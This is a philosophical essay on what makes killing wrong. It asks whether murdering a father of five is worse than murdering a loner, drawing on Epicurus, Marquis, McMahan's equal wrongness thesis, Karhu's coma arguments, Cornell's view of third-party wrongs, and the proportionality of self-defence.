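Someone else might question whether a wrong has to involve a harm. A stranger who naps in an empty house and leaves no trace wrongs the owner without making the owner's life worse. A killer might likewise wrong his victim by making a decision that belonged to the victim. If so, killing the hermit would wrong him even if Epicurus is right that death does not harm the person who dies.

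Philosophers have also suggested a reply based on uncertainty. Epicurus may be right, but nobody has a conclusive proof that he was. On this view, killing people would harm them if he was wrong, so the possibility that he was wrong already gives us a reason not to kill them. Similarly, a roofer who wants to throw old tiles into an alley he cannot see has a reason to look first. That reason comes from the interests of anyone who might be standing there, even if the alley turns out to be empty. In the same way, the reason not to kill the hermit comes from the hermit's own interest in avoiding harm, even if death turns out to be harmless.

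This argument protects the hermit, but it may do so only weakly. Suppose a gunman thinks there is a one in ten chance that death harms its victims. Using the earlier figures, the possible loss of forty happy years then counts for four, while the children's certain loss still counts for ten. Killing the father comes to fourteen and killing the loner to four, so killing the father is more than three times as bad. When the victim's loss counted in full, the figures were fifty and forty. So the more confident someone is that Epicurus is right, the greater the proportional difference the children make between the two killings.

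The argument also seems to allow that, of two brothers who commit identical murders, one does a greater wrong than the other because their evidence for Epicurus's view differs. A defender can accept this, since what people have reason to do, given their evidence, varies with that evidence. He can also deny that the reason must weaken in proportion to the probability, but then he needs to explain how strong it is, because showing that there is *some* reason not to kill the hermit does not show that killing him is among the worst things a person can do.

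An Epicurean might instead say that the wrongness of killing is so certain that it needs no explanation. This is awkward for someone who denies that death is bad, because most people are about as certain that death is bad as they are that killing is wrong.

### Killing as the destruction of relationships

The debate about relationships began with a theory that concerns only the victim. In Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller's *What makes killing wrong?* (2012), Abe robs Betty and shoots her in the head so that she cannot testify against him. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller ask which effect on Betty explains why this is wrong. Her death is the obvious candidate, but the bullet also leaves her totally disabled, by which they mean that she has permanently lost every ability to do anything.

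To separate death from total disability, they imagine that Betty survives. She is conscious but cannot move, speak or control her thoughts. She sees colours and shapes in random order, and feels no pleasure or pain. They judge that she is no better off than if she were dead, and conclude that Abe's original crime was wrong because it took away all her abilities, not because it took her life. A moral theory therefore needs a basic rule against disabling people but not one against killing them. They also conclude that killing someone who is already totally disabled is not wrong, since she has no abilities left to lose.

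An obvious objection is that killing Betty would hurt the people who love her. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller answer that having a loved one totally disabled is just as horrible as having her killed. If Betty is already totally disabled, it is unclear whether her friends would feel any worse if she died, or what reason they would have to.

Bevins (2012), in *Dependent relational animals*, finds this implausible. He asks readers to imagine sixteen-year-old Betty, whose mother bathes and feeds her, brushes her teeth, sings to her and tells her stories. The mother knows that Betty is totally disabled, but she loves her, wants to go on caring for her, and would grieve if she died. Bevins adds that the United States has tens of thousands of patients in a permanent vegetative state, and that many have relatives who would feel the same way.

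Bevins generalises from this case. Killing someone always destroys all of her relationships, and he thinks this is enough to explain why killing is wrong. He does not deny that there are other reasons, and he criticises Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller for looking for a single explanation when a killing usually does many kinds of harm.

The case of Betty's mother is persuasive support for the claim that loss to others can count against a killing even when the victim herself has nothing to lose, but someone with an additive account can agree with that. The case does not establish the general theory, on which loss to others is also what makes it wrong to kill a healthy person, who has a great deal to lose.

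Bevins holds that destroying a relationship does more harm the stronger the relationship is, and that its strength depends on its length, its kind, and the number of fully conscious beings in it. A friendship of twenty years is usually stronger than one of twenty days, and the tie between parent and child is stronger than the tie between co-workers. By these measures, shooting the father of five destroys five strong relationships that the loner does not have. The measures fit dependence less well, because a six-month-old baby has had the shortest relationship with the father but may need him the most.

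The third factor also shows that Bevins's theory is not purely others-based. He says that killing Julie's husband would be worse than killing her cat, because it would harm two people instead of one. The two people must be Julie and her husband, so Bevins counts the end of the marriage as a harm to him as well as to her. An Epicurean would deny that it harms him.

Bevins suggests, as an "initial sense", that a relationship matters morally if at least one party to it is conscious. Bob's relationships with his wife, his horse and his car all count, but the relationship between a chair and a desk does not. On this view, hardly anyone is completely without relationships. Even a hermit may have relationships with a goat, a vegetable garden, or a hut that he built himself. Killing him ends these relationships, though no other person loses anything.

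This is the theory's best reply to the hermit case, but it does not make killing the hermit a very serious wrong. By Bevins's own third factor, a relationship with only one fully conscious party is weaker than a relationship between two people. Suppose the hermit cares only about an old car. A vandal who wrecks the car and a murderer who shoots the hermit destroy the same relationship. If destroyed relationships were all that mattered, the two crimes would be equally bad. We need a victim-based explanation of why the murder is far worse, one that includes what else the hermit loses, such as his mornings, his plans and his thoughts.

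Bevins's remarks on abortion raise a similar problem. He imagines Jane, who is twelve weeks pregnant and has told no one. He assumes that the fetus has never been conscious and has formed no relationships of its own, but Jane has a relationship with it, so ending the pregnancy is bad in one respect. Her right to control her own body might outweigh this, and Bevins says his theory is compatible with either permitting or forbidding abortion. He also thinks it explains why killing a newborn is worse than killing a fetus, since by then more people have seen, heard and held the child. But if Jane did not know she was pregnant, there would seem to be no relationship to destroy, so the fetus's protection would depend on whether she knew.

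For totally disabled patients, the practical question is organ donation. Sinnott-Armstrong and Miller argue that their theory undermines the rule that surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead. Bevins objects that taking the organs would kill the patient and destroy her relationships, and that any decision must consider this harm, though he does not say it must always be decisive. On his view, a patient whose mother sits with her every day therefore has some protection. Another patient in the same condition, whose relatives have all died, seems to have none, because neither she nor anyone else is conscious of any relationship she has.

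A relational theory could avoid many of these results by appealing to the victim's capacity for relationships instead of his actual relationships. The hermit could make friends if he came down from the mountain, and a murderer destroys that capacity whether or not the hermit would ever have used it. The revised theory therefore protects him as fully as anyone else. But the capacity belongs to the hermit, so the explanation of the wrong is now victim-based. The father of five has the same capacity, so the theory would need to add something about his children to explain why killing him seems worse.

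## Theories on which killing wrongs the victim

On the two main victim-based accounts, killing is wrong either because the killer takes away a future that the victim would have valued or because he fails to respect the victim as a person. Both imply that killing the hermit is gravely wrong, but they differ on whether some murders are worse than others.

### Losing a valuable future

Marquis describes the future that a killer takes away as the experiences, activities, projects and enjoyments that would have made up the rest of the victim's life. The victim already values some of these and would have come to value others as he grew older. In his view, the loss of biological life does not matter in itself. In *An Argument That Abortion Is Wrong*, Marquis compares dying now with falling into a coma now and dying thirty years later without ever waking. Dying now does not seem worse, although the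 coma includes thirty more years of biological life.

This account explains why murder is among the worst crimes, since murder takes the victim's whole future and a robbery or a beating spoils only part of it. The account also fits Marquis's view that people with incurable cancer regard the loss of their future as what makes an early death so bad.

A rival view is that killing is wrong because it thwarts the victim's desire to go on living. Marquis objects that it is also seriously wrong to kill people who are tired of life or suicidal. He adds that we want to live because life is good. If life were good only because we wanted it, a dying man could make his death harmless by no longer minding it. On Marquis's view, then, killing a loner who has stopped caring whether he lives is still wrong if good years lie ahead of him.

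On this account, the father's children matter only through what they add to his own life. Marquis lists friendships among the goods that make a future valuable, and years with one's children surely belong there too. But he denies that a person's future is valuable because other people value it. The children's need for their father therefore adds nothing to what he loses. A loner who would have enjoyed solitary walks as much as the father would have enjoyed family suppers loses just as much by being killed.

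Marquis claims only that having a valuable future is enough for a strong presumption against killing someone. This leaves open whether killing is more wrong when the future is longer or better. To show that it is, McMahan points out, one must also assume that if harm to the victim is part of what makes killing wrong, a killing that harms its victim more is more wrong, other things being equal. He calls the resulting view the Harm-Based Account. A stronger version makes the wrong proportional to the harm, so that killing someone with forty good years left would be twenty times as wrong as killing someone with two. On either version, killing the young villager in McMahan's example is more wrong than killing the old one, which most people deny.

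The Harm-Based Account also seems to imply that killing a newborn is worse than killing a man of forty, because the newborn loses more years. To fix this, McMahan discounts a future good when the victim has only weak psychological connections to the person who would have enjoyed it. A newborn has hardly any memories, plans or beliefs to carry forward, so its loss counts for less. But the discount hardly affects adults, who all have fairly strong connections to their own futures, so the revised account still implies that killing the old villager is much less wrong.

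### Respect for a person's worth

To explain why the two killings might be equally wrong, McMahan distinguishes the value of a life from the worth of the person who lives it. The value of a life is how good its contents are for that person. A person's worth is his moral importance, which stays the same whatever happens to him. Losing his job, health and friends can make his life go badly without making him matter less.

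McMahan suggests that the badness of death depends on the value of the life the victim loses, while the wrongness of killing depends on the victim's worth. A murderer treats an equal as an inferior and claims an authority over the victim's life that only the victim has. People are owed respect for their worth regardless of what they achieve, even if they do evil.

McMahan thinks people's worth has something to do with the psychological capacities that distinguish them from animals, such as self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy, though he is unsure. But some people are more rational than others, and if worth rose steadily with such capacities, killing a clever person would be worse than killing a slow-witted one. Animals, at the lower end of the scale, pose a problem too. Killing a young dog seems worse than killing a decrepit one, apparently because the young dog loses more.

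In *Killing and Equality*, McMahan deals with both problems by placing two thresholds on a scale of psychological capacity. Below the *threshold of respect*, the wrongness of killing depends mainly on how much harm the victim suffers. Above it, killing is wrong because it violates the respect owed to the victim, and the amount of harm he suffers makes no difference. Above the *threshold of equal worth*, greater capacities bring no greater worth. McMahan supposes that the two thresholds coincide, and he calls everyone above them a person. On this *two-tiered account*, the dogs are on the lower tier, and the father, the loner and all the villagers are on the upper one.

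The father and the loner therefore have equal worth, and killing either is an equal failure of respect. The money and care the father gives his children do not change this, because a person's worth does not depend on how valuable his future would be to himself or to anyone else.

Children become rational and self-conscious gradually, but on the two-tiered account their moral status jumps when they cross the threshold. McMahan could make the jump smaller by letting worth keep rising above the threshold, but then cleverer adults would have greater worth than other adults. In *Challenges to Human Equality*, he tries adding a middle tier, where protection against killing increases with psychological capacity until it reaches the full adult level. This removes the jump but doesn't explain why differences in capacity should matter below that level and not above it. He ends by suspecting that our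 belief in equality rests on "distressingly insecure foundations".

### What the equal wrongness thesis covers

The upper tier is meant to support the equal wrongness thesis. McMahan states this as the view that the wrongness of killing a person does not vary with the harm to the victim, with the victim's age, intelligence, temperament or social circumstances, or with whether people like or despise him. Dworkin's octogenarian misanthrope combines several of these factors, and on the thesis none of them makes murdering him less wrong.

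The thesis allows some killings to be worse than others because of differences in, for example, the killer's intentions or the number of victims. McMahan's list of permitted differences does not mention effects on third parties, though he says the list is incomplete. Karhu does mention them, and this exception is why the thesis does not cover the father-of-five case.

Someone who accepts the thesis can therefore think that killing the father is worse, but needs a separate argument about the children to support that judgment.

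The thesis can set aside the loss to other people and still hold that it makes no difference whether people like the victim, because popularity and loss are different things. Suppose a town loathes its landlord, who has five young children at home, and adores a barman whose customers would be just as happy in the pub across the road. The town's feelings don't affect how wrong it would be to murder either man, because popularity has no bearing on their worth. But the landlord's children would lose their father, and the thesis leaves open whether that makes killing him worse.

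A well-liked man usually leaves more mourners. If that makes killing him worse, it is because his friends suffer. If they had all died an hour before him, he would have been just as popular in life, but nobody would be left to grieve.

McMahan also counts other people's attachments directly in one case. People with very severe cognitive impairments may fall below the threshold of respect, but he argues that everyone, even a Martian, has a reason to protect them out of respect for the relatives who love them. This reason does not depend on the impaired person's own worth. McMahan does not extend the argument to victims above the threshold, but it is hard to see why a daughter's love for her father should stop mattering because he is rational.

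Some of McMahan's wording suggests a broader thesis. In the 2008 article, he writes that no facts about a victim affect how wrong it is to kill him, except those that make him liable or deserving to be killed. Taken literally, this covers the fact that he has five children. But the context concerns the victim's own loss and character, and when McMahan later compares saving a saintly person with saving a wicked one, he stipulates that the effects on third parties are roughly equal. He would not need to stipulate this if he thought such effects never mattered.

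The restriction makes the thesis easier to defend, but the thesis then applies to few actual pairs of murders, since almost any two victims leave different people behind. It is mainly useful for ruling out certain reasons for thinking one murder worse than another. A prosecutor who accepted it could not argue that a victim's youth or good looks made the crime worse, but she could still mention his children.

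### Killing compared with knocking someone unconscious

In 2007, the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen developed a serious challenge to even the restricted thesis. As Karhu explains it, Lippert-Rasmussen showed that three plausible claims conflict. The first is the equal wrongness thesis. The second is that knocking someone unconscious is more wrong the longer they stay unconscious. The third is that taking a given amount of conscious life from someone is equally wrong whether one kills them or knocks them out.

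Suppose one man has fifty years left to live and another has one. If killing each man is as wrong as putting him in a coma for the rest of his life, and a fifty-year coma is a greater wrong than a one-year coma, then killing the first man is worse. Lippert-Rasmussen concluded that we should give up the equal wrongness thesis.

Karhu accepts this conclusion but thinks the argument has a gap. Killing is most like knocking someone unconscious when the victim never wakes up. But someone who believes that all murders are equally wrong may believe the same about all permanent comas, however long the body survives. Karhu therefore brings in a period of unconsciousness from which the victim recovers. His argument runs as follows:

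1. Killing someone who has one month left to live is as wrong as making her unconscious for that month, so that she never wakes.
2. Making someone unconscious for her final month is as wrong as making someone unconscious for a month halfway through her life, after which she wakes up.
3. So killing someone who has one month left is as wrong as making someone unconscious for a month halfway through her life.
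4. According to the equal wrongness thesis, killing someone who has one month left is as wrong as killing someone who has fifty good years left.
5. So, if the thesis is true, killing someone who has fifty good years left is as wrong as making someone unconscious for a month halfway through her life.
6. That is absurd, so the thesis is false.

If killing a healthy person is justified only when it saves at least twenty lives, step 5 implies that the same is true of making someone unconscious for a month. Almost everyone would accept making someone unconscious for a month to save far fewer lives.

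The philosopher Matthew Hanser would reject step 1, because an unconscious person still exists and a dead person does not. Karhu replies by comparing two kinds of brain damage. One destroys the parts of the brain that have the capacity for consciousness. The other leaves those parts intact but destroys a brainstem network they need to function. Some theories of personal identity imply that only the first ends the person's existence. But if neither victim will ever be conscious again, inflicting one kind of damage seems no worse than inflicting the other.

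Whether the victim's body stops working also doesn't seem to matter. Suppose a patient in a temporary coma is about to go on life support. Her heart and lungs will stop if an attacker destroys her brain before doctors connect the machine, but not if he does it afterwards. Karhu finds it very hard to believe that waiting until she is connected would make the attack less wrong.

Step 2 is more vulnerable. The last month of someone's conscious life might be special because nothing comes after it. Frances Kamm has argued that death is bad in itself, apart from the goods it prevents, because it means that "everything is all over for one". To test how bad this could be, Karhu imagines creatures who come into existence as fully formed persons, live happily for three months and die painlessly. If the mere ending of conscious life were bad enough to outweigh those months, it would have been better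 for them never to have lived. Karhu cannot believe this, and doubts that the ending could outweigh even one happy day.

Daniel Cohen and Morgan Luck defend the equal wrongness thesis in another way, by arguing that the wrongness of knocking someone unconscious depends on the share of his remaining conscious life that it takes. Knocking someone out for a month is therefore much more wrong if he has a month left than if he has fifty years. Karhu tests this principle on two alien species, one of which lives for two years and the other for a thousand. Knocking out a member of either species for its final year takes all the conscious life it had left, so the principle treats the two wrongs as equal. This is hard to accept, because the short-lived alien loses half of its whole life and the long-lived one loses a thousandth.

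Karhu also gives a positive argument for step 2. Calvin, his twin Caleb, and Dylan will each live for exactly 1,000 months. Dylan has lived for 999 of them, and the twins have lived for 500. A fast drug knocks a person out at once for a month, while a delayed drug does so only in the last month of his life. If someone slips Dylan the fast drug and Calvin the delayed one, each man is unconscious for the last month of his life. The two acts differ only in when the drug takes effect, so they seem equally wrong. Slipping Calvin the delayed drug also seems as wrong as slipping Caleb the fast one, since each twin loses one month and keeps the other 499 he had left. It follows that drugging Dylan is as wrong as drugging Caleb, although Dylan will never wake and Caleb will wake in a month.

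To resist this argument, a defender of the thesis has to reject one of the two comparisons. He might say that drugging Dylan is like murder because it ends his conscious life. But the delayed drug also ends Calvin's conscious life, a month early. If that is like murder too, it must be far worse than making his twin miss a month now. If it isn't like murder, a delay of about forty years makes the difference between a minor wrong and something close to murder. Both answers are hard to accept, so I think the argument succeeds against the unqualified thesis.

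The thesis that killings are equally wrong may survive if it excludes victims who have very little time left. McMahan, in *Death, Killing, and War*, maintains that killing a thirty-year-old seems no worse than killing a forty-year-old, but concedes that our intuitions may begin to break down when the victim would have died very soon anyway. Karhu's argument also applies to longer periods, though with less force. If the victim has ten years left instead of one month, the thesis implies that killing someone with fifty good years ahead is as wrong as putting someone in a ten-year coma. That is still hard to accept but no longer absurd, because losing ten years in the middle of one's life is a catastrophe.

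### If the thesis is false

If the equal wrongness thesis is false because the victim's own loss matters, killing the father may be less wrong than killing a younger man with no ties. Suppose, as before, that the father is forty and loses forty good years, and that his five children together lose as much as ten such years contain. If both losses count equally towards the wrong, killing him is as bad as taking fifty good years from a loner, so killing a loner of twenty-five with fifty-five good years ahead is worse. If the children's loss counts for only half as much, the father's total falls to forty-five, and killing the loner is worse as long as he is more than five years younger than the father. These figures are invented, and a theory of respect need not add losses in this way. But on any view that gives substantial weight to the victim's lost years, a modest difference in age could outweigh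 a large difference in family ties.

The father's life expectancy also affects what his children lose. If he has a month to live, killing him deprives him of a month of life and them of a month with him. They would soon have been grieving and without his wages anyway, although a murder may bring horrors that an illness would not. The equal wrongness thesis implies that, leaving the children aside, killing him is as wrong as killing a healthy man. Without the thesis, his loss and most of theirs may count for little, and killing a healthy loner could be much worse than killing the dying father.

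Karhu's argument concerns only how much conscious life the victim loses. It gives no reason to think that murder is worse when the victim is popular, clever or charming, and it does not show that the children's loss matters. But it undercuts any attempt to extend the verdict on the young and old villagers to the children's grief, because that verdict rests on the assumption that the victim's lost years make no difference.

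## Harm to dependants as an additional wrong

People who think it worse to kill the father rarely think that killing the loner is a minor matter. They think both gunmen did something terrible to the men they shot, and that one of them also did something terrible to five children. The additive argument sets this thought out in steps:

1. Killing an innocent person wrongs that person, whether or not anyone depends on him.
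2. There is also a moral objection to seriously harming innocent people without justification.
3. A gunman who murders a father of five takes the father's life, and he also foreseeably does serious harm to five innocent children without justification.
4. When two separate objections apply to an act, the objection to the whole act is stronger than either would be alone.
5. So, other things being equal, killing the father is more wrong than killing the loner.

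An Epicurean may reject step 1, but this only widens the gap between the two killings. Step 3 is mainly a factual claim, and it is false of some fathers, such as the one whose children don't know or care where he lives. Anyone who accepts that the children will suffer badly but still thinks the two killings are equally wrong must reject step 2 or step 4.

Grave as taking a life is, a killer can add to the wrong by also harming other people, as step 4 requires. Suppose the bullet passes through the father and hits a woman standing behind him, who never walks again. Hardly anyone would deny that this gunman did something worse than one whose bullet stopped in his victim. Ewin, who thought that dependants make no difference, would have to explain why five bereaved children differ from one injured passer-by.

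The most likely explanation is that the woman had a right not to be shot, while the children had no right to their father's life. This returns the dispute to step 2, since we often harm people without wronging them. A friend who persuades the father to spend a year at an Antarctic research station may make his children miserable, but he does not seem to wrong them. Their misery is still a reason for the friend to keep quiet. That reason seems weak because going to Antarctica is the father's decision, whereas the gunman's victim made no decision.

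### Glover's version

Glover defended a view of this kind in *Causing Death and Saving Lives*. His direct objection to killing is based on the victim's autonomy and the value of life for the victim. According to La Vie des idées, he also counted the overall consequences, including side-effects such as the suffering of the victim's family, indirect damage to others, the loss to society and the act's influence on other people's behaviour.

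The direct objection applies to killing the hermit as well as the father, and the side-effects add to the case against killing the father. Glover thought an act's side-effects were no less relevant to judging it than its intrinsic qualities. He therefore has no difficulty with step 2, because he only needs to show that the children will suffer, not that they had any right against the gunman.

According to the review, Glover favoured a form of rule utilitarianism, on which acts are right or wrong according to the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally followed them. So the harm to these particular children matters indirectly, through its bearing on which rules to adopt. The best rule against murder might make no distinction between victims with families and victims without. A rule utilitarian could then regret the children's loss without calling their father's murder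 a worse breach of the rule.

### Do the children have a complaint of their own?

Glover's version may also seem to leave something out. The father's eldest daughter will probably think that the gunman did something to her, rather than regard her loss as an unfortunate consequence of the murder, like the cost of the police investigation.

Many philosophers believe she can be right about this only if he violated one of her rights. In Jonker's (2023) formulation, one person has a right that another do something if and only if the other would wrong her by inappropriately failing to do it. Molina (2026), in *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart, by Nicolas Cornell*, uses the name "wrongs-entail-rights" for the part that matters here, that wronging someone always involves violating her rights. On this view, the gunman wrongs the daughter only if she had a right against him that he not kill her father.

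That would be a strange right. People can usually waive their rights, but the gunman would be no freer to shoot if the daughter told him to go ahead. Rights over other people also have an ugly history. Schaus (2023), in *Wrongs to Us*, recounts that English common law once let a husband sue anyone who injured his wife, because it treated her as something like his property. A wife could not sue anyone who injured her husband. The legal theorist Robert Stevens objects that "[w]e do not have (moral) rights to our spouses", and children do not own their parents either.

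The moral philosopher R. Jay Wallace seems to think that relatives have claims of their own because mistreating a person damages the interests of those close to him. Schaus doubts that having such an interest is enough to give someone a claim. A man may be attached to Taylor Swift as well as to his wife, but an assault on Swift does not wrong each of her fans, so Wallace needs to explain which attachments give people a claim.

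Schaus's explanation is that some people share a life. His main example is an American couple, Alan and Kathleen Lundgren. In 1976 the brakes on Alan's car failed on a motorway exit ramp, and the accident damaged his spinal cord. He sued the repair shop for negligence, and Kathleen sued as well. She told the court about the dancing, bowling, walks on the beach and boat trips with their two children. She could still walk on the beach alone, so her complaint was that the two of them could no longer do it together. Schaus argues that couples like the Lundgrens act as a unit, much as business partners do, and can hold rights jointly. On his view, the repair shop violated a right that belonged to both of them, so Kathleen does not have to claim a right over Alan.

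A killing destroys such a unit altogether. Schaus thinks it plausible, though far from obvious, that parents and children also form units, with the parents making most decisions at first and fewer as the children grow up. This account fits a fifteen-year-old who helps plan the family's holidays better than a six-month-old baby, who makes no decisions but needs her father more.

### Cornell's alternative

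The legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell rejects the assumption behind this problem, arguing in a 2015 article, *Wrongs, Rights, and Third Parties*, and a 2025 book, *Wrongs and Rights Come Apart*, that we can wrong people without violating their rights. One of his examples is a drunk driver who kills someone's child or spouse. The bereaved relative may fittingly resent the driver for what he did to her, and may demand an apology and some attempt at amends. Cornell thinks these responses, which are those of someone who has been wronged, make sense even though she had no right over the person who died.

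In *Wrongs Without Rights*, Scott Hershovitz (2017) explains Cornell's view that rights determine who can demand what before anyone acts, while wrongs determine who has special standing to complain afterwards. On this view, the daughter has that standing if the gunman's conduct was wrong and injured her, even if the right he violated was her father's.

Relatives often complain on the victim's behalf, but they can also have a separate complaint of their own. Kahn's *Third-Party Forgiveness* opens with a passage from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* about a mother whose child has died under torture. She may forgive the torturer for her own suffering, but she has no right to forgive him for the child's. If there are two things to forgive, there seem to be two wrongs. Similarly, the children of the cold father who pays the rent may have no wish to speak for him, and still be furious with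 his killer because they lost their home.

Hershovitz's main objection is that Cornell's view allows complaints to spread too far. He imagines a physical therapist who lets slip to a patient that the previous patient was sexually abused by her father. The remark wrongs the previous patient by breaching her privacy. It also leads the second patient to believe, falsely, that her own father abused her. Her father, driving carefully on his way to see a lawyer about the accusation, hits a child who has stepped into the road. The child would not have been hurt without the breach of privacy, but it is hard to believe that the therapist wronged the child. Cornell acknowledges that legal systems may have reasons to cut off such long chains. Hershovitz replies that the problem is not limited to law, since it would be just as unfair for the child's parents to blame the therapist.

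The father's children are near the start of such a chain. Nothing has to go unexpectedly wrong for the murder to harm them, because his death itself deprives them of their father. The objection is more troubling when applied to people further along it, such as the man who marries the daughter twenty years later and lives with her depression. Cornell's view needs a limit somewhere, but any sensible limit would include the five children.

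A second problem is that the children's complaint may not make the murder any more wrong. How wrong the murder is depends on objections that are supposed to guide the gunman before he fires. If the complaint only gives the children standing afterwards, it may affect only what he owes them. Cornell (2020) discusses a related gap in *What Do We Remedy?* Suppose one man punches someone with an unusually brittle skull and breaks it, and another throws the same punch at someone with a metal plate in his head and breaks only his own fist. Both men violate the same right, but the first has far more to make up for. Cornell points out that what we resent, apologise for and try to remedy varies in degree with the damage, while violations of a given right do not. Likewise, both gunmen violated a man's right to life, but the one who shot the father has more to answer for.

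To get from "more to answer for" to "more wrong", the additive argument needs only the claim that the children's suffering was already a reason not to shoot, which seems hard to deny. Whether the children also have rights affects how much their suffering counts. If it is only a bad effect, preventing five similar bereavements elsewhere would balance it. If each child has a right against the gunman, balancing it should take more, just as saving one life is not enough to justify killing someone. So the additive argument can succeed without rights for the children, but it then supports a smaller difference in wrongness between the two killings.

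### Intended, foreseen and unknown harm

Suppose a gangster shoots a man to make the man's children suffer. According to the doctrine of double effect, intended harm is harder to justify than harm that is merely foreseen. On this view, the gangster's act is worse than that of a robber who shoots the same man for his wallet and knows that the children will suffer, but does not care.

Glover doubted the doctrine. According to La Vie des idées, he thought we often cannot separate intended from foreseen effects without being arbitrary. If he was right, the robber and the gangster wronged the children equally, although the gangster may be a worse man. The disagreement makes little difference to step 3, because the doctrine excuses foreseen harm only when the act aims at a good end important enough to outweigh it, and stealing a wallet is not such an end. Defenders and critics of the doctrine can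 therefore agree that the robber had no excuse for harming the children.

It is harder to say what follows if the gunman did not know that his victim was a father. Cornell's book describes a shop worker who dislikes a customer and falsely tells him that the South Bridge has reopened. A colleague overhears. Later that day she has an asthma attack, heads for the hospital by way of the bridge, and finds it closed. Cornell thinks the liar owes her an apology, although he never had her in mind.

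Sandy Steel (2025), in *Are Wrongs Always Right Violations?*, suggests changing the case so that the worker is careless instead of dishonest, which makes the colleague's grievance seem less clear. Steel observes that the law also tends to hold people responsible for unforeseeable harm when their conduct was highly culpable. Murder is among the most culpable kinds of conduct, so if a spiteful lie can wrong a colleague the liar never thought about, a murder can presumably wrong the victim's children even if the murderer didn't have them in mind.

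The harm to the children was also foreseeable, because anyone who shoots a stranger of forty knows that the victim may have children. But the gunman who shot the loner without knowing anything about him knowingly took the same risk. If half the men on the road have young children, each gunman took a one-in-two chance of leaving children without a father, and only one of them did so. If wrongness depends on the risks that people knowingly take, the two murders are equally wrong. The additive argument therefore applies to gunmen who know nothing about their victims only if the actual results of an act can make it worse.

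Many people accept in other cases that luck can affect how wrong an act is. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian seems to have done something worse than one who gets home safely, though others insist that both did the same wrong and only the outcomes differed. People who hold the second view can still accept the additive argument when the killer knows about the children, as in many murders, since people are often killed by someone who knows them.

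### Whether dependence and grief count alike

If only suffering matters, an hour of a mourner's grief counts as much as an equally bad hour of a child's hunger. Losing someone you depend on then differs from losing someone you are attached to only in how much harm it does. The two may differ more if we ask who has a complaint against the killer.

Young children have a right to care and support from their father, and the gunman makes it impossible for him to provide it. Schaus mentions that American law lets people sue an outsider who wrongly interferes with a contract. Similarly, the gunman can wrong the children by preventing their father from doing what he owed them. This explanation does not treat the father as their property, because the right they hold is against him. It covers the baby, who has no shared plans with her father, and the children of the cold father, who do not love him.

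This argument does not cover the adored uncle, because he owes his relatives no support and they have no right to his continued company. On Schaus's idea of a shared life, some of them may have a complaint if he was closely involved in the family's affairs, but a neighbour who was fond of him from a distance has none, although the neighbour's sadness still counts as suffering. So the case for a separate wrong is stronger for dependants than for mourners. In practice, people who lose support usually lose someone they love as well. In a 1955 case summarised by Jentes (1956), in *Torts*, five young children sued a driver who had negligently injured their mother, and they claimed for the loss of her support, care and affection together.

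### An attacker with five children

Self-defence is a good test of the additive account because it removes the victim's own objection to being killed. Suppose a man tries to murder a woman with a knife, and she can save herself only by shooting him dead. By attacking her, he has lost his right not to be killed in her defence. Philosophers say that he is *liable* to be killed. But he has five young children at home, who had no part in the attack.

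Almost everyone thinks she may shoot the father in self-defence, but accounts of the children's complaint differ on whether the children make shooting him harder to justify. If they had a right against everyone that their father not be killed, she would infringe the rights of five innocent people by defending herself, and might owe them an apology, which seems wrong. On Cornell's view, people who suffer from an act have a complaint only when the act was itself wrong, and hers was not. The children therefore have a complaint against their father, who risked their future to commit a murder, but not against her.

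The dependants still suffer, however, and writers on self-defence take suffering into account even when the defender is in the right. In *Proportionate Defense*, McMahan describes proportionality, roughly, as the requirement that the bad effects of a defensive act not be excessive in relation to the good ones. He distinguishes *narrow* proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are liable to some harm, from *wide* proportionality, which concerns harm to people who are not. McMahan's *The Limits of Self-Defense* applies the wide requirement to an innocent bystander whom the defender would kill as a side-effect. Killing him would be proportionate only if his death were substantially less bad than the harm it prevented. Dying is presumably about as bad for him as it would be for the defender, so she may not kill him.

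The same thought limits defence on a larger scale. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, notes that the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 gave NATO a just cause for war, but that most people think defending the country militarily would have been horribly wrong because it risked global nuclear war.

These examples concern people whom the fighting itself would kill or injure. An attacker's children suffer in a different way, but it is not obvious that the difference matters. Even if the attacker alone is responsible for what happens to his children, it does not seem to follow that the woman can ignore them. Suppose he attacks her with his baby strapped to his chest, and her shot would kill them both. He is to blame for putting the baby there, but she would still need a justification for killing it. Since his responsibility does not cancel the baby's interests, it is hard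 to see why it should cancel those of his children at home.

If the children's loss does count, it will seldom change what she may do. On the invented figures used earlier, she would lose forty happy years by dying, and the children's combined loss would equal ten such years. Their loss is substantially less than the one she prevents, so she may shoot. At most, she might have to accept slightly more risk before shooting, perhaps that of spraining an ankle while climbing a fence. A defender also usually knows nothing about her attacker's family.

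Lesser threats are more difficult. Suppose the man intends to cut off her leg, which would be as bad for her as losing five happy years, and again only a fatal shot will stop him. Most people would let her shoot a childless attacker. But if his five children would together lose ten happy years if he died, killing him would harm innocent people more than losing her leg would harm her. The wide requirement then seems to imply that she must give up her leg for the sake of her attacker's family, which few people would accept.

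A defender of the additive account could answer that we should compare losses one person at a time. Each child loses two years' worth, which is well below the woman's five, so she may shoot. But this method gives the same result whether the attacker has one child or fifty, and the father-of-five intuition seems to depend partly on the number of children. The defender would have to say that totals affect how serious a murder is but not how much an innocent woman must give up to spare others. That position is plausible, since people are often morally permitted to refuse to sacrifice a limb for a greater benefit to others. But shooting the attacker would impose a loss on his children, and refusing a sacrifice normally imposes no loss on anyone, so the permission would also have to cover some harm to innocent people.

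## The objection that morality would turn on social ties

If the children's loss makes it worse to kill their father, then how wrong it is to kill someone depends partly on who needs or loves him. Many people find this disturbing. It seems to give lonely people less protection, value people for their usefulness, make a murder less wrong when an heir benefits, and make murdering a famous singer worse than murdering a parent. These objections need separate answers, and an additive account can answer some much more easily than others.

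### Less protection for people without ties

Some people have no ties because they are shy, because their neighbours despise them for no good reason, or because everyone they loved has died. Suppose a flood drowns a man's wife and five young children. An additive account implies that killing him is less wrong after the flood than before, because his family no longer provides an extra reason not to kill him.

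In *The Value of Life*, Harris (1985) described a similar injustice. He imagined having terminal cancer and then being hurt in an accident, where rescuers pass him over because he has only months to live. Because he was unlucky once, he is "no longer worth saving". Harris was writing about life expectancy, but the bereaved man could make the same complaint about his lost social ties.

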